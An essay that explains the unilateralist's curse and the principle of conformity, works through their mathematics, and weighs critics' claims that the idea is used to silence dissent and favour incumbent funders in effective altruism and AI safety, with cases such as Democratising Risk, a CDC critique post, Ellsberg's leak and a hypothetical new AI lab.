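# The unilateralist's curse as a tool of conformity and gatekeeping

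## The unilateralist's curse and the principle of conformity

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take a harmful step too often when any one member can take it alone and each acts on their own estimate of its value. The Oxford researchers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) modelled the idea mathematically in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* and proposed a rule of restraint. People concerned with the risks of AI now cite it when they urge one another not to publish, found or fund something on their own judgment. Critics reply that the argument can also keep people quiet and protect whoever already holds the money.

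In the paper's first hypothetical example, a group of scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally creates an airborne strain of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help people build defences against such a virus, but it could also give a design to someone who wants a weapon. Most of the group think the risk is too great. One disagrees and mentions the finding at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The scientist who speaks is not acting selfishly, and has weighed the same benefits and dangers as the others but reached a more optimistic conclusion. Because one person can release the information alone, the most optimistic member's view determines the outcome for the whole group.

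A real example in the same paper is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia in the nineteenth century. Many people there could have brought them in. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England, partly for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### The model

Take N agents, each deciding whether to take a step whose true value to everyone is V\*. A negative V\* means harm. Nobody knows V\*. Each agent sees it through a random error d, so that their estimate is V\* + d, and acts if the estimate comes out above zero. Write F(x) for the chance that an error is no larger than x. An agent then holds back from a harmful step with probability F(−V\*). If the errors are independent, all N agents hold back with probability F(−V\*)^N, and the chance that somebody acts is

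P = 1 − F(−V\*)^N

Suppose V\* = −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so that the harm is about as large as a typical error. F(1) is then 0.841. A single agent goes wrong about 16% of the time, and at least one of five agents goes wrong 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues say the chance passes 50% at four agents, but the formula gives 49.9% for four, so it first passes 50% at five. The last column below gives the results for a step twice as harmful.

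| Agents able to act | Chance somebody acts, V\* = −1 | Chance somebody acts, V\* = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 29% | 4% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

These agents are not rash, since their errors average out to zero, and the average of their estimates gets closer to the truth as the group grows. But the highest estimate, not the average, determines whether anyone acts. The highest of five such errors is on average 1.16 standard deviations above zero, and the highest of ten is 1.54 above.

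The last column is much lower because few people want to act on a plainly terrible idea. Someone nearly always acts on a mildly bad one, about which sensible people disagree. With a hundred agents, though, someone goes ahead with even the worse idea 90% of the time.

Freedom to act also reduces missed opportunities. When V\* = +1, a lone agent wrongly holds back 16% of the time, while five agents all hold back only about once in ten thousand times. The damage from the curse therefore depends on the mix of good and bad proposals. If steps worth +1 and −1 are equally common, one free agent gains 0.34 per occasion on average and a group of five gains only 0.21. If three steps in four are good, the group of five does slightly better than the lone agent (0.61 against 0.59). Much of the disagreement over the curse is about that mix, which the formula cannot determine.

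### What has to be true for the model to apply

Four assumptions carry the result, and real cases strain each of them.

The agents all want what is best for everyone and differ only in their estimates of the facts. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier draft by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), explains in an endnote that people who act from self-interest can go wrong because their interest differs from the common good, which is a different problem with different remedies. If people disagree about what counts as good, there is no single V\* for them to misjudge.

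The 97% chance of a harmful step with twenty agents assumes that their errors are independent. If all twenty relied on the same flawed report and added nothing of their own, they would act together or hold back together, and the chance would fall to the 16% of a single agent. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in the 2013 draft that real agents probably have overlapping information and are unsure how many others there are. Anyone who uses the table to estimate the danger from the number of agents alone will therefore tend to overstate it.

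One person can irreversibly reveal a secret, but many other steps only begin a process in which someone else can still catch a mistake. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, gives the example of a researcher whose computer screening turns up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because drug development has many later stages designed to find side effects. Bostrom and colleagues hold that the curse is milder but still present when people can undo a step, since undoing it wastes resources and the harm may come before anyone notices.

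The final assumption is that the value of the step does not depend on who takes it. This is reasonable for publishing the recipe for a virus, but less so for selling a dangerous product, because a careful firm and a careless one may do very different amounts of harm.

### Auctions and vetoes

The unilateralist's curse is related to an older idea in economics, the winner's curse. In an auction for something whose exact worth nobody knows, the bidder with the highest estimate wins, and the highest estimate is usually too high. Experienced bidders therefore shade their bids, offering what the item would be worth to them given that they have won, which is less than it seemed worth beforehand.

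An altruist can reason in the same way by asking what the step is worth if their own choice settles the outcome because nobody else acts. If four capable colleagues saw the same opportunity and passed it up, their decisions are evidence about its value, even if none of them explained why.

Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which any one member can veto a step, so good steps fail too often. In their example from Norse myth, the goddess Hel promises to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr stays in the underworld. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. With the same arithmetic and the sign reversed, a step worth +1 that needs the consent of five independent judges fails 58% of the time.

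The veto case is directly relevant to the dispute over gatekeeping, which here means that an established party controls who may act, publish or receive funding more tightly than the risk justifies. A group that tries to prevent rash action by giving every member a veto replaces a bias toward action with a bias toward inaction.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity as a remedy. Under this principle, agents who face the curse should become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. It applies to blocking as well as acting. They describe three ways to follow it.

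One remedy for the unilateralist's curse is shared deliberation, in which the agents pool their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, hoping to resolve their disagreement. This fails when they cannot find one another or when sharing the information is itself dangerous.

Another way to counter the curse is for each agent to adjust their estimate of the action's value by assuming that they are the most optimistic, and to act only if the action still looks good. In practice, this means setting a higher bar as the number of agents grows.

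The last is deference in action, in which agents keep their own opinion of the step but leave the decision to a law, a custom, a vote or an imagined vote. Bostrom and colleagues offer a slogan for this policy, "comply in action, defy in thought."

Under the model's assumptions, with five agents and steps worth +1 and −1 equally common, a majority vote yields an average of 0.47 per occasion out of a possible 0.50, compared with 0.21 when everyone acts freely. This large gain is a strong argument for some kind of collective procedure wherever the model fits. Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should have a vote, and they concede that the historical record may not support the principle.

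Under the principle, people may still disagree with the majority and keep arguing. Under deference in action, a scientist who thinks the group is wrong about the virus can go on telling the group so indefinitely, but gives up the right to settle the matter alone.

### The people who use the idea

Armstrong fully accepts the mathematics but argues that it matters little most of the time, because societies already have institutions that absorb individual error. States that negotiate have to share their estimates. Markets even depend on founders who back ideas that most people think worthless, though these founders are usually wrong. Caution becomes important in three cases where such protection is missing: small chances of enormous harm, weakly regulated areas, and new technologies. He writes that future AI combines all three.

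Two overlapping communities took that idea seriously and made the curse part of their common vocabulary. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and it supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety. The rationalist community, a network around the forum LessWrong, focuses on reasoning and took up AI risk early. The entry on the curse in the EA Wiki, the EA movement's reference work, recommends group decision procedures, deliberation before acting, or a norm of deferring to the beliefs or actions of the other members. The deference norm is looser than the slogan about complying and defying, and a newcomer who knew only the entry could take it as advice to believe what everyone else believes.

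Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. For most of its history, it worked as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains the name change, made in November 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled on the EA Forum in 2026, estimates that it gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026. The next-largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, moved about $60 million in 2025 and may reach $350 million in 2026, so the lead is large but shrinking in proportion.

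The frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of them have close ties to the same donors. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Tuna and Moskovitz gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit through their foundation in 2017, and that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Early in 2025 the couple moved the Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle, partly, Tuna said, to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

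### The critics' charge

Critics say that the way these communities use the curse silences dissent, discourages outsiders and entrenches incumbents, meaning any funder, laboratory, agency or profession that already holds the money, access or authority in a field. Critics often make these claims together, but each needs different evidence, and one could be true without the others.

The argument about dissent appears in a comment on the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. The commenter reasons that a group judges best when its members have formed their views separately, because agreement between people who think differently counts for more. Forming such views requires some members to take seriously the possibility that the group is wrong, a habit that someone worried about unilateral action will want to discourage. The commenter advises people to think alone and act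 together, which is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend, so the complaint concerns what happens to the principle once it becomes a social norm.

Evidence that people in EA are afraid to dissent is easier to find than evidence that the unilateralist's curse is the reason. About ten anonymous members wrote *Doing EA Better* around the time the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor, collapsed. They report that critics use pseudonyms because they could lose jobs and grants by criticizing openly. They put the most weight on dependence on a handful of funders, which would make people afraid to dissent even if nobody had heard of the curse.

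Sempere (2024) makes the bluntest statement about incumbents in *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism*. He writes that if he wants to do something risky on his own, he has to beware of the curse and build consensus. Meanwhile the main funder, which he estimates directs about 90% of the movement's money, gave $30 million to OpenAI and treated the decision as its own business. Sempere is describing the movement's atmosphere from personal experience, and he names no project that anyone stopped by invoking the curse. If the double standard he describes is common, it would still be a fault, because the model applies to rich funders too.

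However, the model can seem to favour large funders, because the correction grows with the number of agents who could take the same step. Thousands of people can write a blog post or start a small project, but very few can make a $30 million grant, so someone who applies the formula mechanically will ask for much more restraint from the blogger than from the foundation. The formula corrects only the bias that comes from having many independent deciders. A lone decider still errs 16% of the time in the worked example, and a foundation's errors may do much more harm than a blogger's.

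Bostrom and colleagues warned of a related danger in a section of their 2013 draft headed "Empowering powerful groups". They wrote that the principle could help those who already have power to coordinate better. They imagined a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could wreck it by walking out, and argued that society is better off if each boss follows his own judgment. The 2016 paper omits this section but keeps its other example, the whistleblower Daniel Ellsberg.

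Outsiders are said to hear the warning most and to be least able to do anything about it. The LessWrong post opens with the observation that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting, and its author fears another drag on progress in a world that already punishes nonconformity in many ways. An insider can reasonably be asked to share their reasoning with the other people who could act, because the insider knows them, but a newcomer may spend months trying to reach people who have no time. In spring 2026, a Coefficient Giving staff member wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that most of the philanthropic capital waiting to go into the field depended on a tiny number of advisers, and that the funder had closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time recruiting founders themselves.

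That is a shortage of staff, and it would slow newcomers down even without any theory of restraint. By September 2026 the same funder, Coefficient Giving, was also publicly calling for founders to start ambitious AI safety projects through its *Project Tailwind*. This fits poorly with the picture of an incumbent that wants outsiders to hold back, though Coefficient Giving still decides which of them it will fund.

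## Criticism and dissent treated as unilateral action

Someone who thinks a funder or laboratory is making a serious mistake can keep that view private, tell others, or act on it, for example by starting a rival project. The principle of conformity clearly applies to acting on the view. It is less clear how far the principle applies to telling others, which is the subject of most complaints that the curse silences dissent.

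The slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" does not cover speech. Shared deliberation, the first remedy that Bostrom and colleagues propose, requires people to say where they disagree. Yet several of the paper's examples of unilateral action are acts of speech, such as a scientist mentioning the virus at a conference or a newspaper naming a murder suspect before the police bring charges. The slogan also applies to only one of the three remedies, and the other two require people to revise their beliefs. A reader could therefore use the paper either to defend an outspoken critic or to urge that critic to reconsider.

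### The argument for holding criticism back

The argument for restraint starts with the harm that publishing a criticism can do, such as turning donors away from good work or damaging trust in an institution that people need. Many people know roughly what the critic knows and could have published it, but have kept quiet. The person who does publish is therefore probably the one who most underrates the harm, and ought to hold back.

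The premise about harm is true, but criticism usually does harm by persuading people, and others can reply. The group learns something when the critic is right, and when the critic is wrong, someone who knows better can explain why, which also helps anyone who privately shared the mistake. A correction rarely reaches everyone who saw the original claim, and a donor who has left may not come back. Even so, most criticism is more like Armstrong's malaria drug, which later stages of testing would check, than like an escaped virus.

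The number of people who could publish a criticism matters less than it would in the model, where one person's act settles the outcome. A critic's essay settles very little, because readers still decide whether to believe it and the funder still decides whether to change anything. Some warnings leave no time for these decisions. If someone announces that a bank is about to fail, depositors may empty it before the bank can answer.

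The weakest premise is that other people's silence shows that they expected harm. Suppose ten people could publish a criticism and nine have stayed silent. If each decides independently, and would publish with a probability of 30% when the criticism deserves publication and 10% when it does not, the nine silences are almost ten times as likely when it does not. Now suppose that only one in ten of those who would otherwise publish does so, and the rest stay quiet to protect their grants, which is not a judgement about the common good. The probabilities fall to 3% and 1%, and the nine silences are only about 1.2 times as likely when the criticism does not deserve publication. Silence is weaker evidence still when people copy it from one another.

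### When the words are the hazard

The argument works much better for information hazards, which are true information whose spread can cause harm. The design of a deadly pathogen is a standard example. One release is enough to make the design available, and no rebuttal makes it less usable. Others who know the design may well have kept quiet because they expected harm, as the model assumes. Even discussing whether to publish the design can spread it.

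Criticism of an institution rarely includes dangerous information. A critic can say that a laboratory stores its samples carelessly without describing how to steal them. Cases are more difficult when only specialists can see the danger. A specialist who publicly explains why a post is dangerous draws attention to the dangerous part, but without an explanation, everyone else would have to take the objection on trust.

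### *Democratising Risk*

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge that study threats to humanity's survival. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) criticized their field for lacking a rigorous and safe method. It focused on what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they considered by far the field's most influential. They argued that moral values were shaping that approach's analysis of risk, and called for a more diverse field and more democratic ways of reaching policy recommendations.

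According to an EA Forum post that accompanied the paper, the published text was version 28 and had been reviewed by about 20people, roughly half of whom the authors sought out because they expected scepticism. Many readers gave careful and respectful criticism. Others told the authors that the movement already welcomed criticism and then, by the authors' account, tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending important funders. Senior scholars said privately that people who criticized central figures could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The authors said they did not know whether these fears were justified. They also said they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the dispute.

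Several funders replied publicly in the same discussion. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, said he was sorry about what had happened and offered to help fund critical work. Another grantmaker wrote that the criticisms would not count as "a black mark" in any of their funding decisions. A third said that whoever had warned the authors did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, expressed interest in funding critiques.

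Such promises are easy to make, but nobody in the discussion cited a case of a funder punishing a critic. One commenter, who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy, said it had funded Cremer's institute steadily and that there was no sign of any grant to Kemp's centre after 2015, so a single paper seemed unlikely to cost either of them much. One author agreed that the senior scholars had offered no convincing evidence, but was concerned that people with influence over junior researchers' jobs and money believed critics would be punished and acted on that belief. If so, critics would have reason to be afraid even if no funder ever punished them.

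Other commenters blamed the paper's quality. In one of the most upvoted replies, a commenter said that it covered too much, asserted more than it argued, and ignored the case for differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. The authors answered that they meant to list open questions, and that nobody expects more orthodox papers to answer every possible objection. The commenter had a fair point that identifying doubtful assumptions is a way to argue against a view, and that the obvious counterarguments deserved an answer. But people can use improper pressure to stop a weak paper too, so this paper's quality does not settle whether anyone tried to stop it.

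The same commenter argued that when believing a wrong argument would cause harm, funders have a responsibility to reduce its reach. Others objected strongly. One replied that ideas call for counterargument, not suppression, and another that funders struggle to separate poor research from conclusions they dislike. When someone raised bioweapons as a counterexample, the reply was that those involve instructions, while the dispute was about arguments. The first commenter later explained that they meant only that funders should stop paying for consistently bad work, and that this paper came nowhere near that point.

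The authors' account shows that some people in the field feared losing their funding, but it doesn't show that anyone used the unilateralist's curse against the paper. It never mentions the curse. The closest it comes is a request, in a long list of reforms, that the movement "stop classifying everything as info hazards". One of the grantmakers also rejected the idea that publishing such critiques is dangerous, which may mean that somebody had argued that publication would do harm. An argument from the curse would also have to infer from other people's silence that the authors were underestimating that harm.

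### A case in which someone did cite the curse

Clearer evidence comes from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. In early March 2020, two LessWrong users posted *Credibility of the CDC on SARS-CoV-2*, a list of statements and decisions by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that they considered misleading or signs of a deeper problem. For example, the agency had reported no spread within American communities while using testing rules that could hardly have detected any. It had also advised healthy people against wearing masks.

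David Manheim, a policy researcher, objected in the comments that the authors had recognized that the post might do harm and had published it without discussing this first, which he called "the very definition of Unilateralist's curse". He worried that the post might go viral and weaken trust in the agency just as the epidemic was taking off. He said that requiring readers to log in would remove nearly all of his concern.

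In *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies*, Pace (2020), an administrator of the site, explained why he did not think the post should come down. He would remove a design for a pathogen that could kill millions, and he saw a similar consensus against revealing weaknesses that an enemy could currently attack. He thought criticism of a government agency was different, because readers were using the agency's advice to decide whether to go out or quarantine, and because failing institutions are most likely to change during a crisis. He also denied that the situation fitted the curse, since it was not a case where 95% of people thought the post harmful and 5% approved.

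Manheim replied that he had never predicted an existential catastrophe and was asking for higher standards. He thought it was reasonable to discuss the agency's failures, but not to tell people who knew nothing about the disease that they would be better off ignoring the agency. He later conceded that he had used the language of information hazards too loosely, and regretted raising it instead of focusing on the post's factual errors.

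Manheim's factual objections led the authors to edit the post to clear up one misleading implication, and its section on the ban on private testing now attributes the ban to other agencies. In a later review, one of the authors judged that five of the descriptions of past events still stood. The same author concluded that the CDC had been right about the low risk from packages, that the authors had been right about masks, and that another dispute was worded too ambiguously to settle. This review was a self-assessment, and it did not measure the effect on public trust, which was Manheim's main worry. Still, the public argument led to the correction of at least one mistake that would have been harder to find if the authors had kept their doubts to themselves.

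### The curse applies to silencing too

Manheim's comments also prompted a more general reply from Davis (2020), *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, which points out that people who block speech rely on uncertain estimates just as speakers do. Suppose a forum gives several people a draft to read before publication, and any one of them can stop it. As in the veto case, the most pessimistic reader decides, and has probably overestimated the harm.

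Someone who warns a critic about the curse should therefore be equally wary of their own objection. A commenter made this point to Manheim by asking how many people he had consulted before posting his criticism of the CDC post. He answered that he had often discussed the general issues with experts, and that three people had since confirmed his judgment of this post.

Davis writes that he sometimes suspects people of citing the curse to protect an interest group's power. He gives no example and acknowledges that he may simply be paranoid.

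The symmetry has limits, because an objector has a true veto only if the author cannot publish elsewhere, and most authors can. The people who wanted to stop *Democratising Risk* could discourage its authors but could not block them. If every reviewer had held a veto, the paper would probably never have appeared. A veto is also much easier to justify for a pathogen design than for an essay, because nobody can recall a published design, while a forum that wrongly blocks an essay can usually publish it later.

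Two procedures avoid giving the decision to the most extreme person. The early readers can take a majority vote, or the forum can publish first and let its members vote down a harmful post, an option Davis discusses. Voting after publication suits ordinary mistakes, but it does little for someone whose home address a post has revealed, because readers may have copied the address before the votes come in.

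### Dissent at AI companies

Public examples from 2025 or 2026 of someone citing the curse against a critic are hard to find, even though people at the frontier labs have dissented openly. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a researcher resigning from Anthropic had accused his employer and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes an Anthropic staff member as saying that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Solving alignment here means finding a way to make AI that is far more capable than people act as intended. The companies and other researchers can dispute these assessments, which give nobody a dangerous capability.

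Critics have also faced legal pressure. According to TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, OpenAI sent broad subpoenas to the advocacy group Encode, which had supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and to six other nonprofits that had criticized it. OpenAI asked for their communications about Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It said the groups' opposition raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. A subpoena can frighten a small organization whatever the reason for it, and OpenAI did not need an argument for restraint, such as the unilateralist's curse, to send one.

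The AI Whistleblower Initiative, an advocacy group, reviewed the cases of six publicly named whistleblowers. All six tried internal channels before going outside, which is the first remedy that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. One was Timnit Gebru, who raised concerns about AI ethics research at Google. According to the group, her manager approved publication, but executives then blocked it and pushed her out. Her case resembles a veto more than a rash act by one optimist. Six named cases cannot represent all whistleblowers, and people who never tried internal channels may be more likely to stay anonymous.

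A whistleblower who has tried internal channels must still decide what to do if colleagues disagree. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this problem using the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret record of the hopeless American position in Vietnam. If he had followed the result of an imagined vote among the officials with access to the documents, he would presumably have kept them secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the result might change if the vote included outsiders, many of whom might have wanted the papers released.

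## Who counts as a peer

A peer group here means the people whose ability to act, or whose opinion, counts when someone applies the curse to a decision. The officials who had access to the Pentagon Papers might well have given Ellsberg the opposite advice from the American public. What an individual should do under the model depends heavily on how many peers there are.

### How the number of peers changes the advice

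Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for acting in groups of different sizes whose members cannot communicate. They assume that the true values of possible steps follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that each agent's error independently follows the same curve. A lone agent should then act on any estimate above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

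Someone whose estimate is +0.8 should therefore act in a group of two and refrain in a group of four. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.81 for three agents, so adding one colleague to the group of two reverses the advice.

Even a lone agent who estimates a step's value at +0.8 should expect a true value of only +0.4, because an estimate that far above average probably includes some upward error. The expected value falls to about +0.1 if one colleague considered the same step and passed it up, and to about −0.06 if three did. The agent's own evidence is the same in all three cases, so unless the number of peers is a known fact, whoever sets that number also determines whether the step appears worth taking.

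*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, analyses a simpler problem, in which each agent gets either a good or a bad impression of a risky paper. Suppose each impression is right 75% of the time, good and harmful papers are equally common, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. An agent with a good impression who assumes that nobody else will publish would take so much silence as a bad sign and stay silent too. But if everyone reasoned this way, silence would be no evidence about the paper, and the agent might as well publish. The solution is for agents with a good impression to publish only some of the time. By the post's formula, they should publish about 70% of the time in a group of three and 15% in a group of fifteen.

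The same formula can show what happens when everybody miscounts the group.

| Actual size of group | Size everyone assumes | Chance a harmful paper appears | Chance a good paper never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 44% | 11% |
| 3 | 15 | 11% | 71% |
| 15 | 15 | 43% | 18% |
| 15 | 3 | 94% | Almost 0% |

When agents know the size of their group, the risk of harm is almost the same for three as for fifteen, but miscounting the group does far more damage. Three people who believe they are fifteen suppress most good papers, which is the harm that critics of the curse fear, while fifteen who believe they are three publish nearly every harmful one. A majority vote does much better than either, with an error rate of 16% for three voters and 2% for fifteen, but someone has to decide who the voters are.

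### Four ways to draw the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose voting rules in which the voters are the people able to take the step. They also consider extending the vote to everyone competent to judge the step, or to everyone affected by it. Another possible group is the people who share the agent's values, since all the agents in their model want the same thing.

The EA Wiki advises deferring to the other members of the group. Its definition of the curse implies that these members are altruists with the power to act, but someone in effective altruism could easily take them to be other people in the movement. The wiki's reading list includes Zhang (2020), *Framing issues with the unilateralist's curse*, a collection of short posts on how to frame the problem.

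The four definitions pick out very different people in the two cases discussed below.

| Group | Leaking the Pentagon Papers | Founding a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Able to act | People who could get hold of a copy | People who could raise the money and hire the researchers |
| Competent to judge | Experts on the war, diplomacy and secrecy | Researchers in AI and AI safety |
| Affected | Americans, soldiers and the Vietnamese | Nearly everyone |
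| Sharing the agent's values | Opponents of the war | People who put safety first |

Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among people able to carry out a project may favour enthusiasts, because people who judged it bad may never have acquired the means. Suppose a hundred people consider a project whose true value is −1, and their estimates have the same errors as in the basic model. About sixteen will think it worthwhile. If only those sixteen train for it and raise money, a vote among people able to act will be unanimously in favour and cannot correct their error, because it excludes the 84 who thought the project harmful.

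A vote limited to the agents able to act can also seem unfair to everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three agents who could take an action. Two of them approve of it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful. Letting those millions vote seems morally preferable. However, they may know little about the subject, and when the action is releasing dangerous information, briefing them would itself release it.

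Peers could instead be chosen by expertise, but someone has to decide who the experts are. Armstrong writes that researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous to study them answered their critics partly by citing reviews from scientists whose priorities closely matched their own. Those reviewers were competent in virology, but they had reasons for valuing the work that other people didn't share. A majority of experts may also represent fewer independent opinions than it appears to if most of them follow the same authority.

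Some parties able to act may not deserve a vote. Bostrom and colleagues describe five nations that could each alter the world's climate. Four agree to abide by a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Letting it vote seems unfair to the four, which have given up some of their freedom. Excluding it would give other nations a reason to cooperate, but would not stop it from acting. The fifth nation may also know something the others have missed, so they would do well to hear its evidence even without counting its vote.

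### Ellsberg's four juries

Only fifteen copies of the Pentagon Papers existed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pentagon Papers*. Two were at RAND, a research centre that worked for the Defense Department, and seeing them required the consent of two of their three donors. American Heritage reports that Ellsberg said hardly anyone else had read all 7,000 or so pages, and that he named only Morton Halperin and Leslie Gelb. The people able to act could therefore be those three readers or the larger group with access to a copy. Leaking a document does not require reading all of it, so the larger group is a better count of who could act, but many of its members had less basis for judging what a leak would do.

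People with access to the study would presumably have voted against leaking it, but that also reflects a selection effect, this time toward caution. The government gives clearances to people who agree to keep secrets, so this group was likely to favour secrecy before anyone had considered the study.

Experts might have given a different answer in a different decade. The National Security Archive quotes Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's case before the Supreme Court in 1971, as saying that publication of the Pentagon Papers "affects American lives". In 1989 Griswold wrote in the Washington Post that he had "never seen any trace of a threat to the national security" from their publication. The Federal Judicial Center records that the justices voted 6–3 against stopping the newspapers from publishing. They were deciding whether the government could block publication, not whether Ellsberg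 should have leaked the documents.

Access did not follow expertise either. Gelb, who directed the study, says in WNYC Studios' *What The Press Missed About the Pentagon Papers* that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara never called the secretary of state or the national security adviser about it. Both officials were well placed to judge how disclosure might affect American diplomacy, but a vote limited to people who had the documents could have excluded them.

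Polls of the public produced conflicting answers. In a Gallup survey from late June 1971, 57% of American adults had heard of the New York Times articles. Of those, 58% thought the newspapers had done the right thing and 29% the wrong thing (Gallup, 2021). In a Harris survey from the same year, 70% opposed publishing such documents if there was any doubt about national security, but 58% agreed that a democracy must tell people the truth about how it got into the war (*The Polls*, 1971). The result of a vote of the affected would have depended on the wording of the question. Gallup's survey also came after the first articles, so it could not have guided Ellsberg, and it left out the Vietnamese.

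Ellsberg consulted people who shared his opposition to the war. He asked several anti-war senators to put the study in the Congressional Record or hold hearings on it, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The Pentagon Papers*, and none did. If their inaction counts as votes against publication, Ellsberg was outvoted. But one of them, George McGovern, was preparing to run for president, and he could have wanted the study published while preferring that somebody else take the risk. In that case, his refusal would be weak evidence about the value of the leak.

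Most people with access would therefore have voted against Ellsberg, while most Americans who had heard of the articles would probably have voted for him. The votes of the experts and his political allies are harder to predict. He could have sincerely followed the principle of conformity and reached either decision.

### Who would approve a new AI lab?

A group of researchers who worry about AI risk might want to found a new frontier lab because they expect to be more careful than the existing ones. The answers below about who counts as their peers are inferences from published arguments, since nobody appears to have polled these groups.

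People who could found such a lab would probably approve of the idea, partly because of the selection effect. Many who thought frontier labs harmful went into other work and never acquired the investors or engineers. The existing labs are also able to act, but they might object for the less principled reason that a new lab would compete with them for customers and staff.

Competition makes it harder to infer anything from what capable people do. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a race among developers who individually wish, "or claim to wish", to slow down but fear that others would overtake them. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. In the model, a catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser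 equally. Each player expects to suffer that loss whoever causes it, so it doesn't affect their choice between moving first and waiting. They choose based on the advantage of winning, and even the prospect of a very large catastrophe doesn't deter them.

The model covers deploying a finished system and assumes the loser gets almost nothing, so it applies only loosely to founding a company. But under similar pressures, a capable actor might go ahead while expecting the result to be bad for the world. In the unilateralist's curse, acting is a sign that someone thinks the step is good, but that inference would fail in this case.

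Researchers competent to judge the plan would probably be split. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), competition between labs favors more autonomous, and therefore more dangerous, AI systems, which is a reason to oppose another competitor. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes a race, but first sets out the argument that progress in making AI act as intended may depend on access to the most advanced systems. A new lab with good access could do useful safety research, but it could also push its rivals to move faster. The experts would have to estimate which effect is larger, and people can know a great deal about AI without being able to predict how companies will respond to a competitor.

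Frontier AI affects almost everyone, and the public would probably want conditions on its development. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The statement would require approval from both those competent to judge and those affected before anyone acts, which is much more demanding than a vote among laboratories. But the signatories do not represent the public, which also stands to gain from medical advances and cheaper services. A lab could also work at the frontier without aiming for superintelligence.

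People who share the founders' concern for safety might well approve, provided they also believe that the new lab would be more careful and that the technology would arrive about as soon without it, so the lab would replace less careful work instead of adding to it. Someone with the same values who doubted either claim would vote no. If the founders counted only people willing to join them as peers, they would miss most of those doubts.

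Of the four groups, the first therefore tends to approve, the second is split, the third tends to oppose conditionally, and the fourth tends to approve if certain disputed forecasts are right. The founders' own argument also fits the model poorly, because they claim that the value of founding a lab depends on who founds it. If so, a colleague who declined to found one may have judged their own abilities correctly, but that decision would not be evidence about the founders' abilities.

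### Unknown peers and uncertain allies

A founder or a leaker rarely has a list of peers, since colleagues may be working in secret or may have dropped an idea without telling anyone. An agent can still imagine how peers would vote, but people tend to overestimate how many others share their views. Bostrom and colleagues think an imagined vote would still reduce the bias somewhat, as long as the most optimistic agents realize they are optimistic.

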